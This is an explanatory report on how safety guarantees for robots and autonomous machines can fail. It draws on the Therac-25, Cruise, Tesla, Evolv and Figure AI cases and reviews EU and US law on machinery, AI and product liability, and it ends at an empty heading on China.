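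Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them would make the comparison with human drivers less precise. This is a sensible way to measure the service's overall effect, but it can miss a version that is more dangerous than the rest. If one of twelve monthly versions caused three injuries per million hours and the others caused none, there would be a 37% chance of no injuries all year. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before releasing it, rather than relying on the combined record.

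Even an update meant to improve safety can make a robot more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability assume repairs work, although a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit. They see no way to be confident that a repair has introduced no new fault except to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

Operating hours logged before an update can still be useful evidence after it. If only the policy for gripping boxes has changed, the record of worn brakes and broken wires still applies, provided the robot moves in much the same way. Evidence about collisions is less likely to apply, because a new grip might make the robot turn differently or hold a box in front of its camera. A buyer therefore needs to know what each update changes, and the contract can require the vendor to disclose this.

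Hours from an earlier model should count for even less. Digit 5 has a new leg design, can carry 50 pounds instead of 35, and uses AI to detect people, so most of Agility's 65,000 hours come from robots that differ from it in ways that matter for safety. A company's success with earlier robots is also only weak evidence that a new one will meet its safety target. If four previous robots all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 83%, that the fifth will too.

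Developers can reduce the risk of an update by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version and examining every case in which it behaves differently. They can then install it on a few robots behind barriers. Fifty robots would run for about 17,000 hours in a month, which is enough to reveal an update that makes a robot fall once every 1,000 hours, but not one that causes an injury once every million hours.

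## Past safety guarantees that proved false or were disputed

A vendor can also be wrong about its own record. In February 1986, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, about a patient's skin injury. AECL said the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then, a patient in Georgia had sued the company over radiation burns, and AECL had investigated another injury in Ontario.

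Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits, letters and government files to reconstruct accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. They count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 of the machines existed. Three patients died from the overdoses, one of whom already had terminal cancer. The manufacturer, AECL, had to decide whether software could replace an interlock, as robot makers do.

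### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also weakened them greatly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

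An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justifying either number. If these were hourly rates, both would be better than PL e requires. If the 11 machines each ran 2,000 hours a year for four years, or 88,000 hours in total, the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode even once would be about one in 2,800 at the stated rate. Six overdoses in that time would be one about every 15,000 hours, roughly 17,000 times the stated rate for selecting the wrong mode, though not every overdose's cause was established.

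Testing could not have supported such numbers. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the rule of three puts the upper bound on their rate at one per 900 hours.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it miss corrections during most of that time. So one part of the software set the beam for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch.

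The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The beam overloaded the sensors that measured the dose, so the screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator, used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day without reproducing the error. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested that the first patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the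 error. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students practising on a Therac-20 edited the settings in unusual ways that blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. This comparison is strong evidence for independent interlocks, because both machines had the same software error but only the Therac-20 had hardware protection.

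### How a tiny probability hid the overdoses

After the injury in Ontario in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It improved the switch system and told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. A consultant to the Ontario clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation authority asked for one too. AECL did not install one at the time.

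The number influenced what doctors believed. When the Yakima patient developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff considered her heating pad as a possible cause and X-rayed it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement had kept them from believing it was an overdose.

An unjustified probability can make people dismiss evidence that would correct it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a physicist thinks that one patient in 10,000 has a severe skin reaction for ordinary reasons and that the machine overdoses one in a billion. A striped burn is 1,000 times as likely after an overdose as after an ordinary reaction. After seeing such a burn, the physicist should still put the chance of an overdose at only about 1%. Someone who starts from one overdose in 10,000 patients should put it at 99.9%.

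The apparent lack of other cases was also poor evidence, because American law did not then require hospitals to report such incidents to manufacturers. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

In September 1986, AECL told the FDA that its correction plan "virtually eliminates the possibility of lethal doses" like those in Tyler. In January 1987, another patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A different software error had let the beam come on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming. AECL had not known about this error when it made its claim to the FDA. It had not yet installed the corrections, and its quality assurance manager said, perhaps correctly, that they would have prevented the accident.

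The FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safety. Leveson and Turner quote an internal memo in which an FDA director wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The final corrections included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does.

AECL's later safety analysis assumed 10⁻⁴ failures per hour for every kind of software event. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* criticizes this as like assigning the same failure rate to every possible fault in a car. The criticism is fair, but the new figure was at least close to the accident rate in the example above. AECL also added interlocks independent of the computer for two functions whose software the inspectors could not confidently call reliable.

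In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that before every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. She looked only at accidents, so this does not show how often such calculations are right. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence, not predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme and had lost none covered by it in the 54 years since, though other changes may have contributed.

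Leveson's objection is convincing for software errors, because anyone who knew enough about a particular error to estimate its probability could correct it. It is weaker for relays and brakes, whose failure rates engineers can measure.

### Cruise: a safe state with a person under the car

Developers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for what machine builders call a safe state. A car that detects a problem might reach it by pulling over.

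On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about six metres, and she survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the pullover as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition.

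The robotaxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian after the first car hit her. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), it did not detect her under the robotaxi even though part of her legs was visible on one camera. The paper argues that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in several ways, and that it would not have dragged her if it had waited for a person to confirm remotely that it was safe to move.

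Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, but the right safe state depends on what has just happened, so a car that misjudges the crash can choose the wrong one. Suppose that a car that stays in its lane after a crash has a one in 200 chance of causing a second crash with an injury, and that pulling over prevents this. If the first crash only dented a door, the car should pull over. But if it involved a pedestrian, and there is a one in ten chance that the pedestrian is lying in the car's path, pulling over is 20 times as likely to injure someone as staying put.

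The example humanoid has the same problem because its safe state is sitting or crouching with the power off. If it has just knocked a worker over, it might sit down on the worker. Standing still could be safer, but the robot has to keep its motors running to stay balanced. A vendor that tests the controlled stop only on an empty floor will not discover this problem.

Cruise's account of the crash was also incomplete. The company first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune describes. The contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known almost immediately that the car had also dragged her. Some employees knew as well but did not tell the colleagues who had to brief regulators the next day, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

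Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In its summary of the results, Cruise says its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging at the briefings but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those briefings.

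Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two. This is a good reason to treat the report with caution, although the lawyers severely criticised Cruise's leadership.

Prosecutors examined a written report that Cruise had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* says the report described the accident but left out the dragging. According to Smith, Cruise did mention the dragging in another report, due 30 days after the crash. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report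 To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Under the three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), prosecutors deferred the case. California had revoked Cruise's permit, and the state's utilities commission fined it another $112,500.

Cruise left out that its robotaxi, after hitting a pedestrian, dragged her while pulling over. A crash count would not have revealed this, because it would show one injury crash whether the car stopped or dragged her. Regulators needed to know about the dragging because it showed that pulling over can be dangerous, a risk that could affect the rest of the fleet.

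### Tesla: names that promised too much

Tesla called its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although drivers have to supervise them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against the company over these names. The dispute was about what the marketing led buyers to believe, so the department did not have to prove that the software was defective.

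Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 respectively, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). This argument seems more relevant to the penalty than to whether the names were misleading. A company might reasonably complain if a regulator tolerates a name for years and then punishes its use, but buyers do not learn that the car needs supervision just because the regulator knows about the name.

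After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla, writing that the name Autopilot "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". On 16 December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the judge's proposed decision that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were both misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

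The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to avoid the sales suspension. Electrek mentions a period of 60 days, while Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reports that the sales suspension would not take effect for 90 days.

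Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that drivers must supervise the car. The California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026) that the company would therefore avoid the suspension.

A misleading name can be a safety problem if a driver-assistance system relies on the driver to correct its errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose the system makes a dangerous error every 500 hours and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100. One error then goes uncorrected every 50,000 hours. If the name makes drivers less attentive, so that they correct only 90 out of 100, an error goes uncorrected every 5,000 hours, which is ten times as often with the same software. The DMV's decision does not establish how many crashes the names caused, if any.

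The same could happen with a humanoid robot that needs a remote operator to take over in difficult situations. If its vendor calls it "fully autonomous", the customer may see no reason to check whether the operator is paying attention or whether the radio link works.

### Evolv: a scanner that would detect every weapon

Evolv sells a scanner called Express that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry under their clothes or in bags. Evolv's claims about the scanner resemble a claim that a robot detects every person.

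The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Evolv in November 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that the first count accused the company of false and unsubstantiated claims about how well its Express scanner worked. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that Express would detect all weapons. The company had also said that the scanner would ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles.

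The FTC alleged that the scanner had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing. Even one such miss would disprove a claim that it detects all weapons. The FTC also alleged that harmless items set off many false alarms.

Evolv agreed to settle before any trial, so the allegations about the scanner's performance were never proved. The FTC filed the agreed order for court approval on 26 November 2024, in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order would ban unsupported claims about detecting weapons and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

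To support even a limited detection claim, a vendor has to test enough of each type of object. Suppose a scanner detects all 300 weapons in a test, 290 of them guns and ten of them knives. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of weapons missed is about 1% for this mix, but 26% for knives alone, because the vendor tested only ten. Similarly, if a robot detects a dummy in all 300 tests but the dummy is kneeling in only ten of them, the results reveal little about how reliably the robot detects kneeling workers.

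The vendor also has to achieve its detection rate and its false-alarm rate with the same settings. Testing once at high sensitivity to catch knives and again at low sensitivity to avoid false alarms would not show that the scanner can do both at once. At a school with 1,000 pupils, false alarms for 5% of them would mean 50 unnecessary searches every morning.

### Figure AI: a dispute about a humanoid

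Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risks because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

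Gruendel alleges that he warned the chief executive and chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull. According to the law firm DDG's summary of his complaint, impact tests on the F.02 model showed forces far above those needed to fracture a skull. Futurism reports that he also describes a malfunction in which a robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

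Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan and weakened it after a major funding round, according to the summary in Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*.

Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The press reports from November 2025 cover only the filing of the suit, so they do not show which side is right. Both sides have a financial interest in being believed, because Gruendel is seeking damages and Figure wants to sell robots.

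The claim about forces is plausible for a fast arm. If a robot's hand with an effective mass of 3 kg hits someone's head at 5 metres per second, the impact formula for contact between robots and people gives a force of about 2,600 newtons, 20 times the limit for the skull. The formula is meant for gentle contact, and the mass and speed are not measurements of Figure's robot, so the result only shows that such an arm can far exceed the limit.

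Even if Gruendel is right about the forces, that alone would not make the robot unacceptably dangerous. Many industrial arms can kill people, so factories use fences and interlocks to keep workers away from them. The more important questions are what protection Figure planned, what it removed and why. Dated versions of the safety plan and the original impact data could help answer them. A company can have good reasons to change a plan, such as a new design that eliminates a hazard, but it should be able to show the assessment behind the change.

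### Comparing the failures

The evidence about the five cases is not equally strong:

| Case | What failed, or allegedly failed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Protection depended on software, and the calculated probabilities left out programming errors | Investigation of official files; a hospital reproduced one of the errors |
| Cruise | Pulling over was dangerous with a person under the car, and a report left out the dragging | Technical analyses and the company's admission |
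| Tesla | The names suggested that the cars needed less supervision than they did | Judge's ruling, adopted by the DMV |
| Evolv | The company lacked adequate support for its detection claims | Allegations, settled without a trial |
| Figure AI | The company weakened its safety plan and dismissed warnings | Allegations in a lawsuit, which the company denies |

These cases help show how safety guarantees can fail, but not how often they do, because the cases became public through an injury or a complaint.

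The Therac-25 and Cruise accidents both made it harder for the machine to detect the harm. The overdose overloaded the Therac-25's sensors, so they showed too low a dose, and the pedestrian was under the robotaxi, where she was barely visible to its cameras. A worker trapped under a humanoid robot may also be out of its cameras' view. A pressure sensor on the robot's underside could help, but only if it still works after a fall.

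An independent interlock also makes it less important to know how often software fails. Suppose the software causes a dangerous situation once every 10,000 hours and an independent interlock fails to stop it one time in 1,000. A dangerous situation then gets past the interlock once every ten million hours. If the software is really ten times worse than the vendor thinks, this still happens only once every million hours, compared with once every 1,000 hours without the interlock. AECL had no such margin for error, so its safety claim depended on probabilities that it could not justify.

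The Tesla case is different because people could see the problem without accident data, by comparing the name "Full Self-Driving" with the instruction to supervise the car. A mismatch between a product's name and its manual is probably the easiest failure in the table for a buyer to discover before an accident.

Withheld evidence is much harder to discover. In 1987, AECL's quality assurance manager told users of the Therac-25 that two outside experts had reviewed its software, but he could not name them. He also refused to give users the source code. Cruise's regulators had to rely on a company whose own briefing team did not know the whole story. Leveson and Turner note that users found the Therac-25's problems and forced AECL to respond. Hager could investigate because he had the machine, an operator who remembered exactly what she had typed, and the equipment to measure the dose. A warehouse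 that leases humanoid robots may have none of the recordings needed for a similar investigation unless its contract gives it access to them.

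## What the law requires of safety claims

European law will soon require some robots to make recordings, though a customer may have to negotiate for access to them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most robots sold in the EU but excludes household appliances that certain other EU laws cover, so a humanoid for the home might fall outside it.

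Under the Regulation, the manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Most machines need no outside assessment. The declaration states that the manufacturer has demonstrated compliance, not that the machine cannot injure anyone. If a machine complies but still presents a risk, national authorities must require the manufacturer to remove the risk, or to withdraw or recall the machine.

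### Duties for machines that learn

Some of Annex III reads like a categorical claim. Section 1.2.1 states that faults in a control system's hardware and errors in its logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and that the machine must not let anything it holds fall. If the latter requirement is taken literally, the example humanoid would violate it by dropping a box. The section also states that a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. This would be hard to reconcile with Digit's early safety controller, which made the robot fall when communication failed.

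Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on how its safety software makes decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

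For a learned policy, the movement space is the easier half of the first duty, because a separate safety controller can enforce a boundary whatever the policy commands. The example robot needs 0.98 metres to stop from walking pace. If it is 1.75 metres tall and could then topple outwards, the controller has to begin the stop about 2.7 metres inside the boundary. In an area of 10 by 10 metres, that leaves about a fifth of the floor for walking at that pace. A wall strong enough to hold a falling robot would avoid this loss of space.

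The task is much harder to enforce. A safety controller could allow the gripper to open only above the conveyor belt and stop the robot from lifting more than 11 kg. But a box cutter weighs far less than 11 kg, so these limits would not stop the robot from picking one up.

A vendor can test whether the policy stays within its task, but the results support only a claim about how often it does. If the robot carries out 3,000 varied, representative instructions without going beyond its task, the rate at which it does so could still be as high as one task in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day would average 100 such failures a day.

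The vendor could also define the task so broadly that almost nothing falls outside it, for example as "helping in the warehouse". That would make the first duty easier to meet, but the manufacturer's risk assessment would have to cover everything the definition includes.

The recordings may not reveal when the robot fails to detect someone. The example robot's person detector processes ten images a second, so it makes 144 million decisions in 4,000 hours. If it misses a kneeling worker, a log of its decisions shows only that it found nobody. An investigator would also need the images or data from another sensor, and the Regulation does not specify whether the manufacturer has to keep either. The recorded data also serve only to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a customer who wants them still needs a contract.

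The duty to allow correction could mean that an operator can intervene, that the manufacturer can repair the software, or both. Tightening a limit in the safety controller or restoring an earlier version of the network would be more predictable than retraining it.

Annex III also recognises that some objectives may not be achievable with the current state of the art, but there is no official list of them. Makers of mobile machinery raised the issue in April 2025 because they had no ready solution for the requirement on contact with overhead power lines. According to the European Commission's minutes, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), Germany replied that the group could not endorse a particular state of the art because technology would progress, and the Commission agreed.

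A humanoid maker may well need this clause for falls. But a maker that relies on the clause concedes that some of the risk remains, so it cannot also advertise that the robot cannot cause that harm.

### Which learned safety functions need outside assessment

For the six categories of product listed in Annex I, Part A, a notified body has to be involved. This is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Two of the categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

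Humanoids are not a category of their own, and a policy that only moves the arms and legs does not perform a safety function. Whether the example robot needs an outside assessment therefore depends on how it detects people:

| What triggers the protective stop | Outside assessment of the robot |
|---|---|
| A conventional laser scanner | Not required |
| A built-in network that keeps learning after the sale | Required, but only for that system |
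| A built-in network that the maker trained and then froze | Disputed |

The Regulation itself sets the limit in the second row, and the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm it. A certificate for the detection system therefore does not cover the robot's balance or grip. The same document advises notified bodies that they need not check sales literature, because it is not part of the technical file. That advice answers a question about emission data, but the reason applies equally to safety slogans, so a certificate is not evidence that anyone compared the brochure with the test results.

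The third row matters most in practice because most machine-learning systems have fixed parameters once in use. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that the term includes frozen networks, since their behaviour also comes from learning and can be just as hard to predict. Intertek sells testing services, so it would benefit from this reading.

The wording of Annex III seems to favour the opposite reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, and it prohibits dangerous changes to settings during a machine's "learning phase". Both passages fit a machine that changes while in use. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) also discusses these rules as limits on self-learning.

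But Intertek has the better argument about risk. The detector in the earlier example missed about 2,400 workers a year even though it never changed. A rule that requires outside assessment only for networks that keep learning would exempt many detectors that people's safety depends on.

A frozen detector sold as a separate component may need outside assessment anyway. Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect people, and manufacturers of listed devices can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. At a meeting in April 2025, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and the European Commission confirmed that late standards do not exempt anyone from outside assessment. The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that robot makers build into their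 robots and do not sell separately.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations asked the Commission to delay outside assessment of these AI systems until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the term's meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that the text was clear enough and that notified bodies could assess AI systems without harmonised standards. It also warned that a delay tied to unfinished guidance could last indefinitely.

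ETUC is right about that risk. The Commission's guide is late, and the chapter on AI safety functions is one of those missing. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The group editing the guide had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI. In April, that group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on AI. Even the finished guide will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

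The industry's complaint about uncertainty is also fair. A robot maker that builds in a frozen detector has to decide before 20 January whether to involve a notified body. Involving one is safer, both legally and for the people around the robot.

### How the AI Act's rules for machinery changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product counts as high-risk if the product's own law requires outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Because of this link between the two laws, which Mahler points out, the dispute about frozen networks also affects whether the high-risk duties apply.

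Until this summer, a robot maker could have expected to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so the high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

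The Commission will do this by delegated act, a type of law that it adopts itself. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Parliament and the member states' governments each have two months to object, which they can extend by another two.

The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should not have to assess its AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports that the machinery makers' association VDMA had campaigned against what it called "burdensome double regulation". There is also a safety argument for a single law, because the danger of a missed detection depends on the robot's speed, mass and stopping distance, which engineers already assess under the Machinery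 Regulation.

The replacement duties do not exist yet. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. During the negotiations, VDMA itself warned that a halfway solution might create more confusion than it removed. A company designing a humanoid for sale in late 2028 knows which subjects the new requirements will cover but not what it will have to prove.

From January 2027 until August 2028, robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but not the high-risk requirements for AI. The law that reclassified machinery also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other products to August 2028, so the reclassification did not cause this gap.

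Another concern is that the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the Commission now has to add "health and safety requirements". The difference probably matters little for a detector that often misses people in wheelchairs, because that is a safety problem under either law. It could matter more if a robot's cameras also rate how fast employees work. But such a system can still count as high-risk, because the AI Act separately lists certain uses in employment, whatever the product.

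The new law also changes what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that serve only purposes such as automation or convenience. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people. The example robot's policy automates the carrying of boxes, which suggests it is excluded, but its failure could injure someone, which suggests it is included.

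### What a harmonised standard gives the manufacturer

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers may choose another solution, but then they have to show that it meets those requirements.

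The presumption covers only what the standard covers. The Commission listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 in September 2026, but that standard does not specify how reliable a robot's balance must be. A humanoid robot maker that follows it therefore gains no presumption that its robot is safe from falling.

The September listing was also made under the old Directive and does not automatically count under the Regulation. Which law applies depends on when each individual robot first goes on the EU market. The maker of a robot first supplied on 19 January 2027 can rely on the listing, and the robot may be resold later. An identical robot first supplied a day later has to meet the Regulation, and its maker has a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has listed the standard again.

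Experts were comparing around 670 standards with the new requirements in April, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to attach restrictions where a standard falls short, particularly on subjects such as AI. A vendor that cites ISO 10218 in 2027 should therefore be able to show the standard's new listing and any restriction on it.

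Certificates that notified bodies issued under the Directive stay valid until their expiry date. But if new requirements on AI or cybersecurity apply to a certified product, its maker must meet those too, and a supplementary certificate can cover them.

A listing can also be challenged or restricted later. Germany objected to a standard for garden shredders, and the Commission restricted its listing because of the risk from ejected objects. France has challenged a standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing accidents in which the mowers overturned. If humanoids built to a listed standard kept falling on people, a government could challenge that standard in the same way.

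France has also criticised the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, which France considers incompatible with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Others at the April meeting thought guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The outcome could matter for robots that work without barriers, such as Digit 5.

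Until the Commission lists suitable standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows those listed under the AI Act is presumed to meet the matching requirements for high-risk AI. The first of these, EN 18286:2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to IBF Solutions. It covers quality management, so following it shows that a company has an orderly process for developing and monitoring its detector, but not how often the detector misses a person.

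### Liability for a robot that injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries from a defective product without proving the manufacturer was negligent, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product and whether the product can keep learning after the sale. An advertisement that a robot "cannot hurt anyone" could therefore count against the vendor. If the example robot fell on a visitor, a vendor that had warned that it can fall and that visitors must stay behind a barrier could argue that nobody was entitled to expect more safety. That argument would be hard to make if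 the vendor had promised that the robot was harmless. However, a warning does not excuse every defect.

The Directive also helps people who lack technical evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of injury the claimant suffered. A breach of Annex III could thus help an injured worker win a claim. It is less clear whether the worker could obtain the recordings that the Machinery Regulation requires, since that law reserves them for checks by authorities.

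In many countries, manufacturers can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But a manufacturer that still controls its robots' software remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. Companies cannot claim compensation under the Directive for damaged business property, so a warehouse would have to rely on its contract or on national law if a robot crushed its stock.

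### The United States

In American workplaces, the main legal duty falls on the employer. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the law, has no standard specifically for robots. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA must also show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce the hazard.

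An employer cannot transfer this duty to the vendor. Suppose a warehouse operator buys humanoid robots after a salesperson says they cannot injure anyone, and two of them then fall close to workers. The operator now knows about the hazard and could feasibly reduce it with a barrier. If a third robot fell on someone, the salesperson's assurance would be a weak defence.

OSHA also requires approval for much of the electrical equipment that people use at work. Employers usually meet this requirement by buying products that a nationally recognised testing laboratory has certified. These laboratories are private, and OSHA recognises each one for particular test standards but does not test or approve products itself. A laboratory's mark is evidence only about the hazards that the relevant standard covers. If the standard covers only electric shock and battery fires, the mark provides no evidence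 about collisions.

Standards for robot safety, such as the American version of ISO 10218, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. OSHA can still use them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it, so an employer should have a good reason for ignoring such a standard.

Under advertising law, the FTC requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims, including implied ones, before they publish them. The case against Evolv was about claims that lacked this basis. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would demand. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as laboratory tests, the company must have that proof.

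This rule makes the word "cannot" hard to justify. A vendor with three million injury-free hours has some basis for claiming that injuries are rare under the same conditions, but not that they are impossible. The vendor must also have its evidence before it advertises the claim. EU rules on misleading advertising likewise allow courts or authorities to demand evidence for factual claims in advertisements aimed at either consumers or businesses.

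### China

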